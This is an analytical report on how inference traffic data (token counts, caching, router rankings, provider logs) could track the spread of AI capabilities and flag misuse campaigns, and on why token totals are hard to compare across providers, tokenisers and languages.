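# Using inference traffic data as an early-warning signal of AI diffusion and misuse

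## What inference traffic data is and who can see it

Inference is the running of a trained AI model to produce an output, as opposed to training, the much longer computation that creates the model. Most people and firms use large models by sending requests over the internet to a company that runs them. That company keeps a record of each request, at least for billing. These records are inference traffic data. A typical record includes the time, the account, the model, the amount of text in the request and the response, and any use of outside software, but usually not the text itself.

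The records have become economically important. In March 2026 Liu Liehong, head of China's main data regulator, the National Data Administration, said that tokens were now "the settlement unit linking technological supply with commercial demand" (Fortune, 2026). Tokens are the small units of text that models read and write, and that sellers use for billing. Every seller already counts them quickly, so a change in traffic might give early warning that a capability is spreading, or that someone is misusing a model, before the effects appear elsewhere.

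### The path of a request

A bookkeeping firm might have a program that uses a hosted model to check incoming invoices. The program sends a prompt containing the invoice and an instruction, along with the name of a model and an API key, the credential it needs to call the model. The receiver uses the key to find the account to charge. A key is often the smallest unit a platform can observe, but it does not correspond to a person, because one employee may hold several keys and a software company may serve thousands of customers through a single key.

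Many programs call a model's provider directly, while others go through a router, a service that passes requests through one interface to many models and providers. One router, OpenRouter, handled about 250 trillion tokens in the last full week of November 2026, according to its *State of AI, 2026* (2026). *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the platform, describes its request records, which contain the time, the model and provider, the token counts, the latency (how long the answer took), some routing geography, and whether the user cancelled the request or switched on tools. The study used billing addresses to locate users because network addresses are typically imprecise or anonymised. This can place all of a multinational's staff in the country of its billing address.

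If the bookkeepers' program requests an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own hardware, the router can often choose among several companies that host it. The chosen company splits the text into tokens (a token is often a word or part of one), runs the model and sends back the output. It counts the prompt as input tokens and the answer as output tokens. Some models also generate lengthy reasoning before they answer, and Aubakirova and colleagues count these reasoning tokens as output. Where the router pays the provider from its own account, the provider's billing record shows the router as the customer, not the bookkeeping firm.

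Before answering, the model may return a tool call, which is a request to run outside software, such as a search, a program or a file edit. For the invoice, this might be a lookup in the firm's list of suppliers. The program runs the lookup and sends a second request containing the invoice, the model's first output and the lookup result. A program that repeats this loop many times to finish a task is an agent, and its requests are agentic traffic, though the exact definition varies by source. A single invoice can leave a dozen records under one key, seconds apart, each longer than the one before.

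### Five places to watch from

Five kinds of organisation can observe some part of this traffic, and none of them can observe all of it.

| Observer | What it can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Router | Time, account, key, model, provider, token counts, tool use and payment for each request it passes on; the text of some | Requests that go straight to a provider; models on private hardware |
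| Model provider | Much the same fields for the models it runs, often with the text for some weeks | Other providers' traffic; customers behind a router; copies of its open-weight models that others host |
| Cloud | Requests to the models it sells; machine use and power for the chips it rents out | Other clouds; privately owned hardware; most detail of what its tenants' customers do |
| Network operator | Network addresses, times and volumes of data; token counts if it also sells model access | Account, model, tokens and text of the encrypted traffic it merely carries |
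| Government statistics office | What firms report in surveys or hand over as totals | Individual requests; anything the respondents do not count |

Model providers tend to hold the most inference traffic data. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts, responses and the output of its automatic classifiers. Customers approved for "zero data retention" can keep their content out of the logs, except for images that a classifier flags as possible child abuse material. The exemption doesn't cover account details, usage statistics or billing information, which OpenAI classes as "system data" rather than "customer content".

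Routers keep less text. OpenRouter stores metadata for every request, but it keeps prompts and responses only when the user opts in (one of the two options earns a 1% discount), when a scan flags possible child abuse material, or when the request goes to an endpoint that requires retention to prevent abuse. The company also samples a small number of prompts and uses a model to sort them by subject. The 2025 study used a sample of roughly 0.25% of prompts and responses, and described the sampling as based on users' opt-in. According to the company's documentation, sampling can also include users who have not opted in, and the categories of their prompts are stored without any link to their accounts. Providers behind the router have their own retention policies, according to OpenRouter, as do outside services such as search engines, so the text of one task may be kept in several places or in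 none.

A cloud company that sells access to finished models, as Amazon does through Bedrock, handles the requests to those models. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* shows a sample Bedrock log record with a timestamp, account number, region, caller identity, model, and counts of 25 input tokens and 150 output tokens. The record can also include the full text of the input and output. However, the log belongs to the customer, is off by default, and doesn't cover calls made through some of the service's entry points.

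According to AWS's *Data retention*, customers who use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 through Bedrock must normally let Amazon keep their prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and have its staff review them if necessary. Claude Opus 4.8 has no such requirement. Anthropic does not receive the text in either case. A developer may therefore have no access to the content of traffic to its own model, which is a problem for anyone who relies on developers to spot misuse.

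The other position is that of a cloud provider, which rents out chips on which somebody else runs the model. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on such companies as intermediaries between AI firms and regulators, notes that they already record how customers use their machines, for billing and resource management. It concludes that they could probably tell from existing data whether a customer is training a model or deploying one. This is much less detailed than knowing what the model's users asked. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that each provider's records cover only its own machines and leave out hardware that firms own themselves.

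A network operator that only carries the traffic sees the least of any company on the path, because encryption hides everything except the endpoints, timing and volume. Some network companies, however, decrypt traffic for the provider. For requests to its American and European regional addresses, OpenAI uses a service from the network company Cloudflare to decrypt traffic within the region. An operator can also sell inference itself. *中国电信董事长柯瑞文：10月Token调用规模超120万亿* (杨, 2026) reports that the chairman of China Telecom put the company's own token calls for October 2026 at more than 120 trillion, a figure that no operator could obtain by observing encrypted traffic.

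Statistics offices mostly survey firms about AI use and do not meter it. The U.S. Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey samples about 1.2 million firms in six panels, and each panel answers every 12 weeks for a year, according to the *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026). It asks whether the business used AI in the past two weeks, so a firm that sent a single prompt and a firm that runs agents all night give the same answer. The answers also depend on the question's wording. The survey asked about AI "in producing goods or services" until November 2025 and has since asked about its use in any business function, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

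China's National Data Administration (国家数据局) also runs a survey, under rules set out in its *全国数据资源统计调查制度* (2025). Telecom operators report the traffic of major apps in terabytes, split into 18 types such as video, shopping and games. Firms that sell data services report how many times a week their large models are used. The forms have no type for AI apps and no field for tokens, so China's official count of daily tokens appears to come from a different data collection. That count passed 500 trillion in June 2026, according to TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026).

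### Totals, account metadata and content

The observer's position determines which requests appear in the data. The level of detail matters just as much, and it helps to distinguish three levels.

Aggregate totals are sums over many accounts, such as the tokens that a model or a country processed in a week. They are the easiest data to publish and the least intrusive, but they are ambiguous. TechNode notes of the Chinese figure that a token total measures processing activity, not the number of users or models. The total would double if twice as many people sent requests or if the existing users switched to jobs twice as long.

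Account-level metadata are records for a single account or API key, without the text. Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API*, which customers can use to retrieve their own records, shows roughly how detailed these records are. It reports tokens by the minute, hour or day, broken down by key, workspace and model. It separates fresh input from cached tokens, which the provider has processed before and bills at a lower price, and it counts the use of tools that run on Anthropic's servers, such as web search. This is enough detail to show patterns of behaviour. A key that sends a request every few seconds through the night, for instance, is probably not being used by a person typing. But inferring the cause of a pattern can lead to mistakes, and someone may be watching every step that a seemingly automated key takes. OpenRouter, which sorts keys into human and agentic ones, cautions that its labels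 describe a key's behaviour and do not identify the user.

Content is the text of prompts and outputs, and it shows directly what a user asked for. If a security firm uses a model to test a client's network and an intruder uses the same model to attack it, their token counts, tool calls and timing could be nearly identical. The text may reveal the intruder, but not reliably, because an intruder can pose as a tester.

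Some published figures blur these levels. Making a chart of tokens by subject requires a person or a model to read a sample of prompts, even though the chart looks like an aggregate total. The classifier outputs in OpenAI's logs are likewise metadata derived from content. Such labels belong with content, both for privacy and for any claim about what "metadata alone" can reveal.

The level of detail also affects who should hold the data. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that regulators could obtain high-level usage figures on request, while the provider keeps detailed records confidential unless enforcement or a court case requires them. The paper discusses rented computing power, but the same split would work for model requests.

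### What an early-warning signal has to do

Traffic data have to serve three purposes. The first is to track diffusion, the spread of a capability or technology across models, users, firms and countries. Totals by model and place can partly show this. The second is to detect the deployment of agents, which changes how much work a model does without a person at the keyboard. Analysts need the timing of requests from individual accounts to see this. The third is to catch misuse campaigns. These are organised efforts such as a series of computer intrusions, or a distillation campaign, in which someone collects a model's outputs in bulk, against its owner's terms, to train another model. Campaigns may spread over many accounts that each look ordinary, so detecting them requires linking accounts and often examining content.

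Economists have studied warning signals for longer than AI researchers have, and one of their lessons applies here. *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2013), a Bank for International Settlements working paper, argues that such indicators should be judged by the decision the policymaker faces, and it turns practical needs, such as the signal's timing and stability, into statistical tests. Even an indicator that correlates well with past crises is inadequate if it moves too late or reverses too often for policymakers to act on it with confidence.

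Traffic data can give early warning only if it changes before the effect does. A rise in token use after firms have reorganised their work still measures diffusion, possibly very well, but it comes too late to serve as a warning.

False alarms must also be rare, and how rare depends on how many harmless cases there are. Suppose a platform has a million accounts, of which 100 belong to misuse campaigns, and a detector catches 90 of the 100. If its false-positive rate (the share of harmless accounts it wrongly flags) is 1%, it will also flag 9,999 harmless accounts, and fewer than one flag in a hundred will be correct. A provider that suspended every flagged account would mostly suspend legitimate customers. The same detector might be quite useful if a flag only led a person to review the account.

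Then there is time. If traffic changes T days before the effect, and the data take D days to reach the person who raises the alarm, the lead time (the interval between the alarm and the effect) is T − D. The signal helps only if

T − D > R,

where R is the number of days that the response takes. The delay D varies enormously between observers. Anthropic says that usage data typically appear within five minutes of a request. The Chinese survey covers a calendar year and allows firms until 28 February of the next to file, so a change in early January can take almost fourteen months to reach the 国家数据局.

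R has a value only if somebody knows what the response would be. For a misuse campaign the response is fairly clear, since the provider can suspend the keys, possibly within minutes. It is much less clear what a labour ministry should do if it learns that agentic traffic has doubled in a month, or how long that would take.

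## How tokens are counted and why totals are hard to compare

Token traffic can double without people doing twice as much with AI. Several counting steps lie between a user's text and a published figure, and each can change the figure even when use stays the same.

### Splitting text into tokens

A tokeniser is the software that cuts text into tokens. Developers usually make one by running an algorithm over a large collection of text. The algorithm starts from single characters or bytes, merges the pair that occurs most often into a new unit, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a set size, often between 100,000 and 260,000 units. Frequent strings end up as one token and rare strings as several. Developers train their tokenisers on different texts, so the tokenisers split the same string differently. "Antidisestablishmentarianism" is five tokens in Google's Gemini and nine in the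 first Llama models, as Roberts, Han and Albanie show in *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026).

OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them* gives a rule of thumb of about four characters, or three quarters of a word, per token. Roberts and colleagues tested such rules with ten tokenisers on eight kinds of text. For most kinds, the highest and lowest characters per token among the tokenisers differed by about 20–50%, and for numbers and emojis by 100%. The rule worked reasonably well for some models on everyday English, but text made of random dictionary words averaged only 0.35 to 0.45 words per token.

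Some newer models differ by more than that. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, ran the same 1,997 English news sentences through seven tokenisers. Six of them produced between 52,000 and 54,000 tokens. The seventh, which Anthropic's Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1 share, produced 84,000. A firm that moved its English-language work from a GPT-5 model to Fable 5.1 would therefore use about 60% more input tokens for the same text.

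Language makes a much bigger difference. Serval's figures for translations of those sentences, relative to the English count under the same tokeniser, include these:

| Language | OpenAI (o200k) | Qwen3 | DeepSeek | Gemma 3 | Mistral (Tekken) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.36 | 1.56 | 1.55 | 1.41 | 1.31 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.26 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 1.40 |
| Arabic | 1.43 | 1.66 | 1.70 | 1.52 | 1.30 |
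| Hindi | 1.61 | 4.56 | 2.90 | 1.34 | 1.84 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 6.27 | 6.46 | 2.43 | 14.32 |

If Hindi speakers switched from an OpenAI model to Qwen3, their token count would nearly triple. The pattern is similar for Bengali. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) found that Bengali needs 1.56 times as many tokens as English on GPT-4o and 4.5 times as many on Qwen2.5. A company can also change the count by replacing its tokeniser. According to *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026), GPT-4 needed 4.78 times as many tokens for Hindi as for English, so OpenAI's move to the tokeniser in the table cut Hindi counts by roughly two thirds. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, reports that the choice of tokeniser can change the token count for a single language by a factor of up to four to six.

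Each of these ratios uses the tokeniser's own English count as its base, so a tokeniser that uses many tokens for English looks fair to other languages. The Claude tokeniser's French ratio of 1.45 is lower than Qwen3's, yet it turned the French text into 122,000 tokens, while Mistral's produced 71,000. Normalising by text length doesn't solve the problem either, because the result depends on whether length is measured in bytes or characters. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) compares Bengali, Hindi and English prompts and finds that Bengali uses the fewest tokens per byte but twice as many as English per character, because a Bengali character takes more bytes.

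For early warning, the worst case is a tokeniser that changes in the middle of a series. Anthropic introduced a new one with Claude Opus 4.7 and disclosed that the same input could produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens. Justin Summerville, in *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, measured the change on OpenRouter, which records both the provider's token count and a fixed count of one token for every four ordinary keyboard characters. He compared more than a million requests from before and after users who had mostly used Opus 4.6 switched to Opus 4.7. The provider's count rose by 32–45% relative to the fixed count. Costs rose by only 12–27% for prompts above 2,000 tokens, largely because many of the extra tokens were cached, and fell slightly for shorter prompts, where the new model gave much shorter answers.

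A second count of this kind is a simple way to distinguish the effect of a new tokeniser from new demand. But OpenRouter's version counts each accented letter or non-Latin character as a whole token, so a shift from English to Chinese traffic would inflate it even if the amount of content stayed constant.

### Fresh input and cached input

A program that continues a conversation normally sends the earlier text again with each request. To avoid repeating the computation, the provider can store the intermediate results for the start of a prompt and reuse them when the next request begins with the same text. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists Claude Fable 5.2's prices per million tokens as $8 for ordinary input, $10 for input that the system also writes to the cache, $0.20 for input it reads from the cache, and $40 for output.

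The cache normally expires after five minutes without use, and it works only if the repeated text is identical. A developer who puts the current time near the start of each prompt loses the benefit. The cached share of traffic therefore depends on how developers write their prompts and how long agents wait between steps, as well as on what people ask for.

Companies also report cached tokens differently. For a 50-token question about a 200,000-token document that is already in the cache, Anthropic's "input_tokens" field shows 50 because it excludes cached tokens. OpenAI's input total includes them, according to an answer on its developer forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, so it would show 200,050 for the same request. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, part of an open standard for monitoring software, recommends including cached tokens. Adding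 the two companies' input columns would produce a number with no clear meaning.

An analyst comparing China's official daily token count with OpenRouter's weekly one would first have to know how each treats cached input. Including it can raise a total tenfold or more when agents send most of the traffic.

### Twenty turns of an agent

Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of context, meaning its instructions and some files. Each turn adds 2,000 tokens of tool results and of the model's own writing, and the agent resends everything each time. On turn *t* its input is

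10,000 + 2,000 × (*t* − 1),

which gives 10,000 tokens on the first turn and 48,000 on the twentieth. Over 20 turns the meter records

20 × 10,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 19) = 580,000 input tokens.

The last request contains everything that came before it, so only its 48,000 tokens were distinct, and the meter counted each one about 12 times on average. Longer tasks inflate the total more, because the repeated part grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. At 40 turns, the same agent would send 1.96 million input tokens, 3.4 times as many as at 20 turns, but less than twice as much distinct text.

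The cost of the 20 turns depends almost entirely on the cache. At Fable 5.2's prices:

- With no caching, the 580,000 input tokens cost $4.64.
- With perfect caching, the provider writes 48,000 tokens to the cache and reads 532,000 back, for a total of $0.59.
- If each tool takes more than five minutes to run, the cache expires every time and the agent pays to write the whole prompt again, for $5.80.

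The work and the inclusive token count are identical in all three cases, but the bill varies almost tenfold.

*Measuring tokens*, a guide to counting tokens from an agent's local files, describes the total that includes all repeated context as the closest to what a provider would bill. That total is the right one for checking an invoice, but the 48,000 new tokens are a better measure of how much material the agent has worked through.

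Differing definitions of "input" also affect ratios. *The Token Efficiency Index* (Wong, Das and Dhami, 2026) defines the cache hit rate as cache reads divided by the sum of input tokens and cache reads. For the perfectly cached agent, this rate is 92% if "input" means the new tokens. It would be nearly 100% using Anthropic's input tokens field, which excludes cache writes, and 48% using OpenAI's input total, which already includes cache reads.

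Price tiers add another distortion. Google charges $2 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens, and $4 for longer prompts. Serval simulated an uncached agent that adds the equivalent of 5,000 English tokens to its prompt each turn. The agent reaches the higher price on turn 41 in English but on turn 29 in French. From turn 29 through turn 40, each French turn costs 2.8 times as much as the English one.

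### Hidden reasoning and output

Most providers hide or summarise the reasoning they count as output. In an example usage record from OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were reasoning. The customer paid the output price for all 1,186 but could read only the other 162.

The number of reasoning tokens a model uses depends on the difficulty of the problem and on a setting called reasoning effort, which for some models runs from "none" to "xhigh". According to OpenAI, one problem may take a few hundred reasoning tokens and another tens of thousands. The default effort also varies by model, so a customer who upgrades and keeps the default may see their output token count rise or fall even if the questions and the length of the answers stay the same.

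*Two Emojis of Difference*, which asked eight systems to express the feeling of a text in emojis, gives an extreme example. For Bengali texts, Grok 4 Fast used an average of 295 output tokens to produce 2.6 emojis, or 124 tokens per emoji by the study's measure. The other seven systems averaged between 1.4 and 4.4 tokens per emoji. Raw output counts would make Grok look like by far the most productive system, although most of its output was hidden reasoning.

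### Whether customers can check the count

Published totals include any errors in the bills, so it matters whether anyone can verify the bills. A customer can recount the tokens in visible text only with the right tokeniser, and Claude and Gemini have no public one. Serval had to use Anthropic's counting service, whose counts Anthropic describes as estimates. Customers can't recount hidden reasoning tokens because they don't have the text. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) extends the concern to agent services, which may make model calls that the customer never sees.

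Researchers have proposed several ways to audit token counts. *CoIn* (2025) has a trusted third party check both the number of hidden tokens and whether their content is plausible. In tests, it detected inflated counts up to 94.7% of the time. PALACE, the method in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025), estimates how much reasoning an answer should have taken and compares this with the bill. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the auditor access to the model, and about 70 queries were enough to identify a provider that misreported its counts.

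*Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that audits of this kind cannot guarantee a correct bill as long as the provider controls the evidence. This result is about what a dishonest provider could do without being caught, and is not evidence that any provider overcharges.

Better evidence recorded at the time of each request can make token counts easier to check. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the customer signs an authorisation with spending limits, and the agent software, the router and the provider sign each handoff of a call. The provider's receipt lists five separate counts: newly processed input, cache reads, cache writes, reasoning and output. Either secure hardware or a cryptographic proof ties these counts to the actual computation. An auditor then matches every accepted call to exactly one receipt, which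 exposes duplicates and omissions. With signed receipts alone, the system added 54–66 milliseconds of processing per request.

Such receipts could also help statisticians avoid double counting. When a request passes through a router, the router and the provider each record it, and shared call identifiers would let statisticians match the two records. Verification is less urgent for growth rates than for levels, because a company that overstated every count by a constant 10% would still report the right growth rate.

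### What this does to real totals

OpenRouter's 2026 report shows that token counts can grow much faster than spending. Tokens on the platform rose 25-fold, from 127 trillion in the year to November 2025 to 3.13 quadrillion in the year to November 2026, while spending rose about 9-fold. The gap was wider within 2026. From early January to late November, paid tokens grew 52-fold and spending on them grew 8.4-fold, so the average price per paid token fell by 84%.

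The average price depends on which tokens people buy, so an 84% drop in the average is not an 84% cut in the price of AI. On OpenRouter, an average uncached input token costs the user nearly 8 times as much as a cached one, and an average output token costs 28 times as much. At those prices, if a platform's mix shifts from 50% cached, 45% uncached input and 5% output to 90%, 9% and 1%, the average price drops by about 65% even if no company changes its prices. Long agent sessions push the mix in this direction. Customers also moved towards cheaper models during the year, which lowers the average further.

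The prices different users paid fit this explanation. In the week of 5 January, a million tokens cost $1.00 on API keys that OpenRouter classifies as agentic and $0.82 on those it classifies as human. By the week of 9 November, the agentic price had fallen by 88% to $0.12 and the human price by half to $0.41. A general price cut would have lowered both by a similar proportion.

The two measures could also have led an observer to different conclusions about the autumn. Nearly half of the year's tokens arrived in its last eight full weeks, which looks like a sudden acceleration. Yet from early October weekly spending did not keep up with token use, so someone watching only spending would have underestimated how much more text the models were processing. OpenRouter suggests that customers may have begun to manage their costs more urgently, a possibility that token counts alone would not have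 revealed.

### Choosing a unit

The best unit depends on the question, and the choice can greatly change the answer. In November 2026, agentic keys accounted for 21% of requests on OpenRouter, 54% of spending and 79% of tokens sent.

| Unit | Question it suits | What can move it without a change in use |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | How much text are models processing? | A new tokeniser; longer histories that agents resend |
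| Output tokens | How much are models generating? | A different default for reasoning effort |
| Requests | How often do people and programs call a model? | Software that splits a task into more steps or retries failures |
| Active accounts | How many customers have adopted AI? | One firm that opens many accounts; a reseller that serves thousands through one |
| Spending | How much are customers willing to pay? | Price changes, discounts and better caching |
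| Estimated computation | How much hardware does the use require? | Smaller models; better caching |

The number of active accounts comes closest to measuring diffusion, but like the Census Bureau's survey, it doesn't measure how heavily each customer uses AI. Output tokens are useful for spotting a distillation campaign, whose purpose is to collect outputs. Spending reflects a customer's judgment that the result was worth the money, but it is zero for free models and changes with prices. The blogger Simon Willison noted that Google had scheduled the prices of Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon to double on 1 December 2026. A customer whose use of either model stayed the same would then spend twice as much on it in December as in November.

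Estimated computation needs a formula. A common approximation for a language model is

operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed,

where the active parameters are those the model uses for each token, and cached tokens do not count as processed. For the 20-turn agent, perfect caching cuts the processed input from 580,000 tokens to 48,000. The approximation leaves out the work of relating each new token to the earlier text, which grows with the length of the prompt. It also requires the size of the model, which the owners of closed models rarely disclose, so an outsider can usually apply it only to open-weight models.

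Often the best approach is to keep the token total and split its growth into parts:

tokens = accounts × (requests ÷ accounts) × (tokens ÷ requests).

The growth factors multiply in the same way. Suppose tokens rise 12-fold on two platforms. On the first, the number of accounts grows 6-fold, each account sends as many requests as before, and requests become twice as long. On the second, the number of accounts is unchanged, each sends twice as many requests, and requests become 6 times as long. The first platform is gaining customers, which is diffusion. The second platform's existing customers are working differently, probably with agents. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each factor can be assigned a share of the growth. New accounts contribute ln 6 ÷ ln 12, or 72%, of the rise on the first platform and none of it on the second.

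Multiplying the formula by the average price per token gives spending. On OpenRouter, paid tokens rose 52-fold while their average price fell to about 16% of its earlier level, so paid spending rose 8.4-fold. Tokens per request equals characters per request times tokens per character, and a new tokeniser changes only tokens per character.

The split should be done separately for each model and type of customer where the data allow it. OpenRouter's traffic for the year averaged about 15,000 tokens per request, across both short chats and very long agent sessions. That average would rise if the chat users left the platform, even if nobody who stayed sent a longer request.

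## Router data and the spread of models

A router is well placed to break down traffic by model because its customers call models from many developers through one interface. OpenRouter publishes much of this breakdown. According to OpenRouter, the U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has used the company's request counts to measure how far AI models have spread.

### From a request to a ranking

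Each request adds its input and output tokens to one model's total. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* show these totals for the last day, week and month, along with the change from the previous period. Other charts cover developers, tasks, languages, tool calls and the apps that send the most traffic. Anyone with an API key can download the rankings data, but only for the 50 models with the highest totals each day. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) provides a longer weekly series, from February 2024 to October 2026, compiled mostly from 437 copies of the site in the Internet Archive.

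The cut-off at 50 models has little effect on market shares, since ten model versions accounted for 88% of paid revenue in the median week of that series. It is a bigger problem for early warning, because new models start small and a capability that spread through dozens of lightly modified copies might never reach the list. OpenRouter's list of the fastest-growing models partly fills this gap, as it is open to any model with at least a million tokens in the week. But that list is ranked by percentage change, so in early December a low-priority variant of an old OpenAI model, with 9 million tokens, appeared just below new models with hundreds of billions.

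Aubakirova and colleagues describe how they sorted OpenRouter's 2025 traffic by task. OpenRouter sent at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt in its 0.25% sample to a Google service that assigns topics, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. The researchers dropped topics with a confidence below 0.5 and merged the rest into a few categories such as programming, translation and roleplay.

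Random error is small in such a sample, because 0.25% of even a billion requests is 2.5 million prompts. The 1,000-character limit is a bigger concern. That is about 250 tokens, while the average agentic request in October 2026 carried 86,200, according to OpenRouter. A classifier that still read only the opening would process 0.3% of such a request, and the opening is often the agent's standing instructions. The label might then describe the software that sent the request better than the user's task.

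### Two studies of one platform

Aubakirova and colleagues studied more than 100 trillion tokens, using request records and category labels without seeing the text. Most of their analysis runs from November 2024 to November 2025, but the task categories begin only in May 2025, so the findings about what people use models for describe about half a year. OpenRouter's 2026 report covers the following twelve months, with 3.13 quadrillion tokens in 209 billion requests.

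Three of the first study's five authors worked at OpenRouter, and the other two worked at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter. OpenRouter published the second study itself. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) explains that OpenRouter charged users a 5.5% fee on the credits they bought. The company therefore gains when developers conclude that they need many models and should switch often. This is a reason to be careful with the studies' interpretations, for instance when the 2025 OpenRouter study calls the platform "a representative lens" on how people use language models, but it is no reason to think the counts are false.

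The reports don't quite agree with the public rankings. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), a news report based on the platform's weekly data, gives 7.18 trillion tokens for the week ending 24 November 2025 and 210 trillion for the week ending 22 November 2026, a 29-fold increase. OpenRouter's report puts growth at about 39-fold for the week of 9 November, from a base of roughly 4.7 trillion. Traffic is unlikely to have jumped by half in two weeks and then fallen back to the 5.4 trillion that the report gives for early December 2025. The two series therefore probably count different requests, so it is safer to measure growth within one series.

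### Most of the tokens, a quarter of the money

Open-weight models handled 31% of OpenRouter's tokens in the week of 1 December 2025 and 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. Hardly anyone could have predicted this rise from the earlier data. Aubakirova and colleagues saw the open share climb to about a third during 2025 and wrote that "the equilibrium is currently reached at roughly 30%."

Traffic to closed models grew even as their share fell, so a chart of shares alone could make it look as if customers had abandoned them. Applying the shares to the weekly totals of 5.4 and 250 trillion tokens shows that closed models went from about 3.7 trillion tokens a week to 55 trillion, a 15-fold rise. Open-weight models went from 1.7 trillion to 195 trillion, a rise of more than 100-fold.

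Other measurements of the open share on the same platform include *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) and *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, a blog post by the investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026).

| Source | Period | Open-weight share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue | May–September 2025, average | 21% |
| Demirer and colleagues | August 2025 | 45% |
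| Demirer and colleagues | December 2025 | 25% |
| OpenRouter | Week of 1 December 2025 | 31% |
| Tunguz | Around 1 June 2026 | 69%, counting named models only |
| OpenRouter | Week of 9 November 2026 | 73% |
| OpenRouter | Week of 23 November 2026 | 78% |

The figures for 2025 are hard to reconcile. Nagle and Yue found a share of at most about 30% between May and September. Demirer and colleagues say in their introduction that it was below 30% throughout, but their weekly series peaks at 45% in August. Differences in how researchers treat free versions, and small models they cannot match to a developer, could explain some of the gap. The rise during 2026 is much larger than any of these disagreements.

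Closed models accounted for about 74% of spending on OpenRouter in 2026 but only 22% of tokens, so an average closed token cost roughly ten times as much as an average open one. Open models' share of spending has also grown, however. Nagle and Yue estimated that open models earned only 4% of revenue on the platform in mid-2025, which implies about a sixfold rise. The comparison is rough because their estimate multiplied tokens by list prices, whereas OpenRouter knows what customers paid.

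The reason customers paid so much for closed models is disputed. Nagle and Yue found many cases where users chose a closed model although an open one was cheaper and scored higher on benchmarks. They call this underuse of open models, value it at about $24.8 billion a year across the market, and suggest that switching costs, brand loyalty or distrust of foreign models may explain it. Nagle also works for the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software. But these choices would be sensible if the benchmarks missed something that customers valued. This second explanation matters more for tracking capabilities with this data, because it would mean that an open model with the same score as a closed one is not yet its equal.

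### How long a capability takes to spread

The delay between a capability's first appearance and its wide use has two parts. Choose a test and a score that stands for the capability. Let *t*₀ be the date when the first closed model reaches that score, *t*₁ the date when the first open-weight model does, and *t*₂ the first week in which open-weight models at or above the score carry some chosen share of traffic, say 10%. Then

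delay = (*t*₁ − *t*₀) + (*t*₂ − *t*₁).

The same method works for cheap models, with a price limit in place of open weights.

Nagle and Yue used benchmarks alone to measure how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. For each week, they took the best closed model and counted the weeks until an open model matched it. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the average was 27 weeks for the first half of 2024, 17 for the second half and 13 for the first half of 2025. The latest periods are the hardest to measure because a closed model that hasn't been matched yet has no catch-up time. Leaving it out makes the delay look shorter than it is.

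Router data suggest that new models spread quickly after release. Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that use of a new model on OpenRouter rises quickly and levels off within weeks. Zhang and colleagues followed 277 applications and found that a new frontier version typically entered an application's ten most-used models one week after it reached the platform. Its share within the application peaked after about four weeks overall, three for coding tools and six for roleplay. These figures are for leading models, and a cheap follower might spread at a different speed. But Aubakirova and colleagues report that several open models reached large-scale use within weeks of release.

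If the open model comes 13 weeks after the closed one and takes another six weeks to reach 10% of traffic, two-thirds of the 19-week delay passes before the router records any requests for the open model. The date *t*₁ also matters most for misuse, because an attacker needs only one working copy of an open model and can run it on private hardware, where routers don't record its use. For effects that depend on volume, such as changes in how firms organise their work, *t*₂ is the better date.

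Both a fixed volume and a fixed share of traffic have drawbacks as the threshold for *t*₂ on a platform that grows this fast. One trillion tokens a week was 19% of OpenRouter's traffic in early December 2025 and 0.4% a year later, so a fixed volume would count almost any popular model as widespread by late 2026. A fixed share could miss a model's spread, since the model can stay below 10% while its use multiplies.

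Demirer and colleagues gave each token the benchmark score of the model that processed it, rather than using thresholds. The best model of December 2025 scored above 0.7 on this scale. The median token's score rose from 0.30 in January 2025 to 0.44 at the end of the year, and even the 90th percentile was about 0.6. The median's lag behind the frontier can be measured in time by looking up when the best available model first scored 0.44. A later post by Tunguz, *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, suggests that the gap persists. It finds that 84% of OpenRouter's tokens go to models below the state of the art, and that the six models carrying most of the traffic offer about 77% of frontier performance at 2.5% of the price of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

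Such an average hides large differences between uses. In late 2025 the mean score was 0.51 for programming and 0.32 for translation. The speed of replacement varies even more. According to Zhang and colleagues, a frontier version's share of programming tokens halves in nine weeks and its share of roleplay tokens in seven months, while its share of translation doesn't decline. Programming makes up about half of the traffic that OpenRouter classifies, so the platform's totals mostly show how fast programmers switch.

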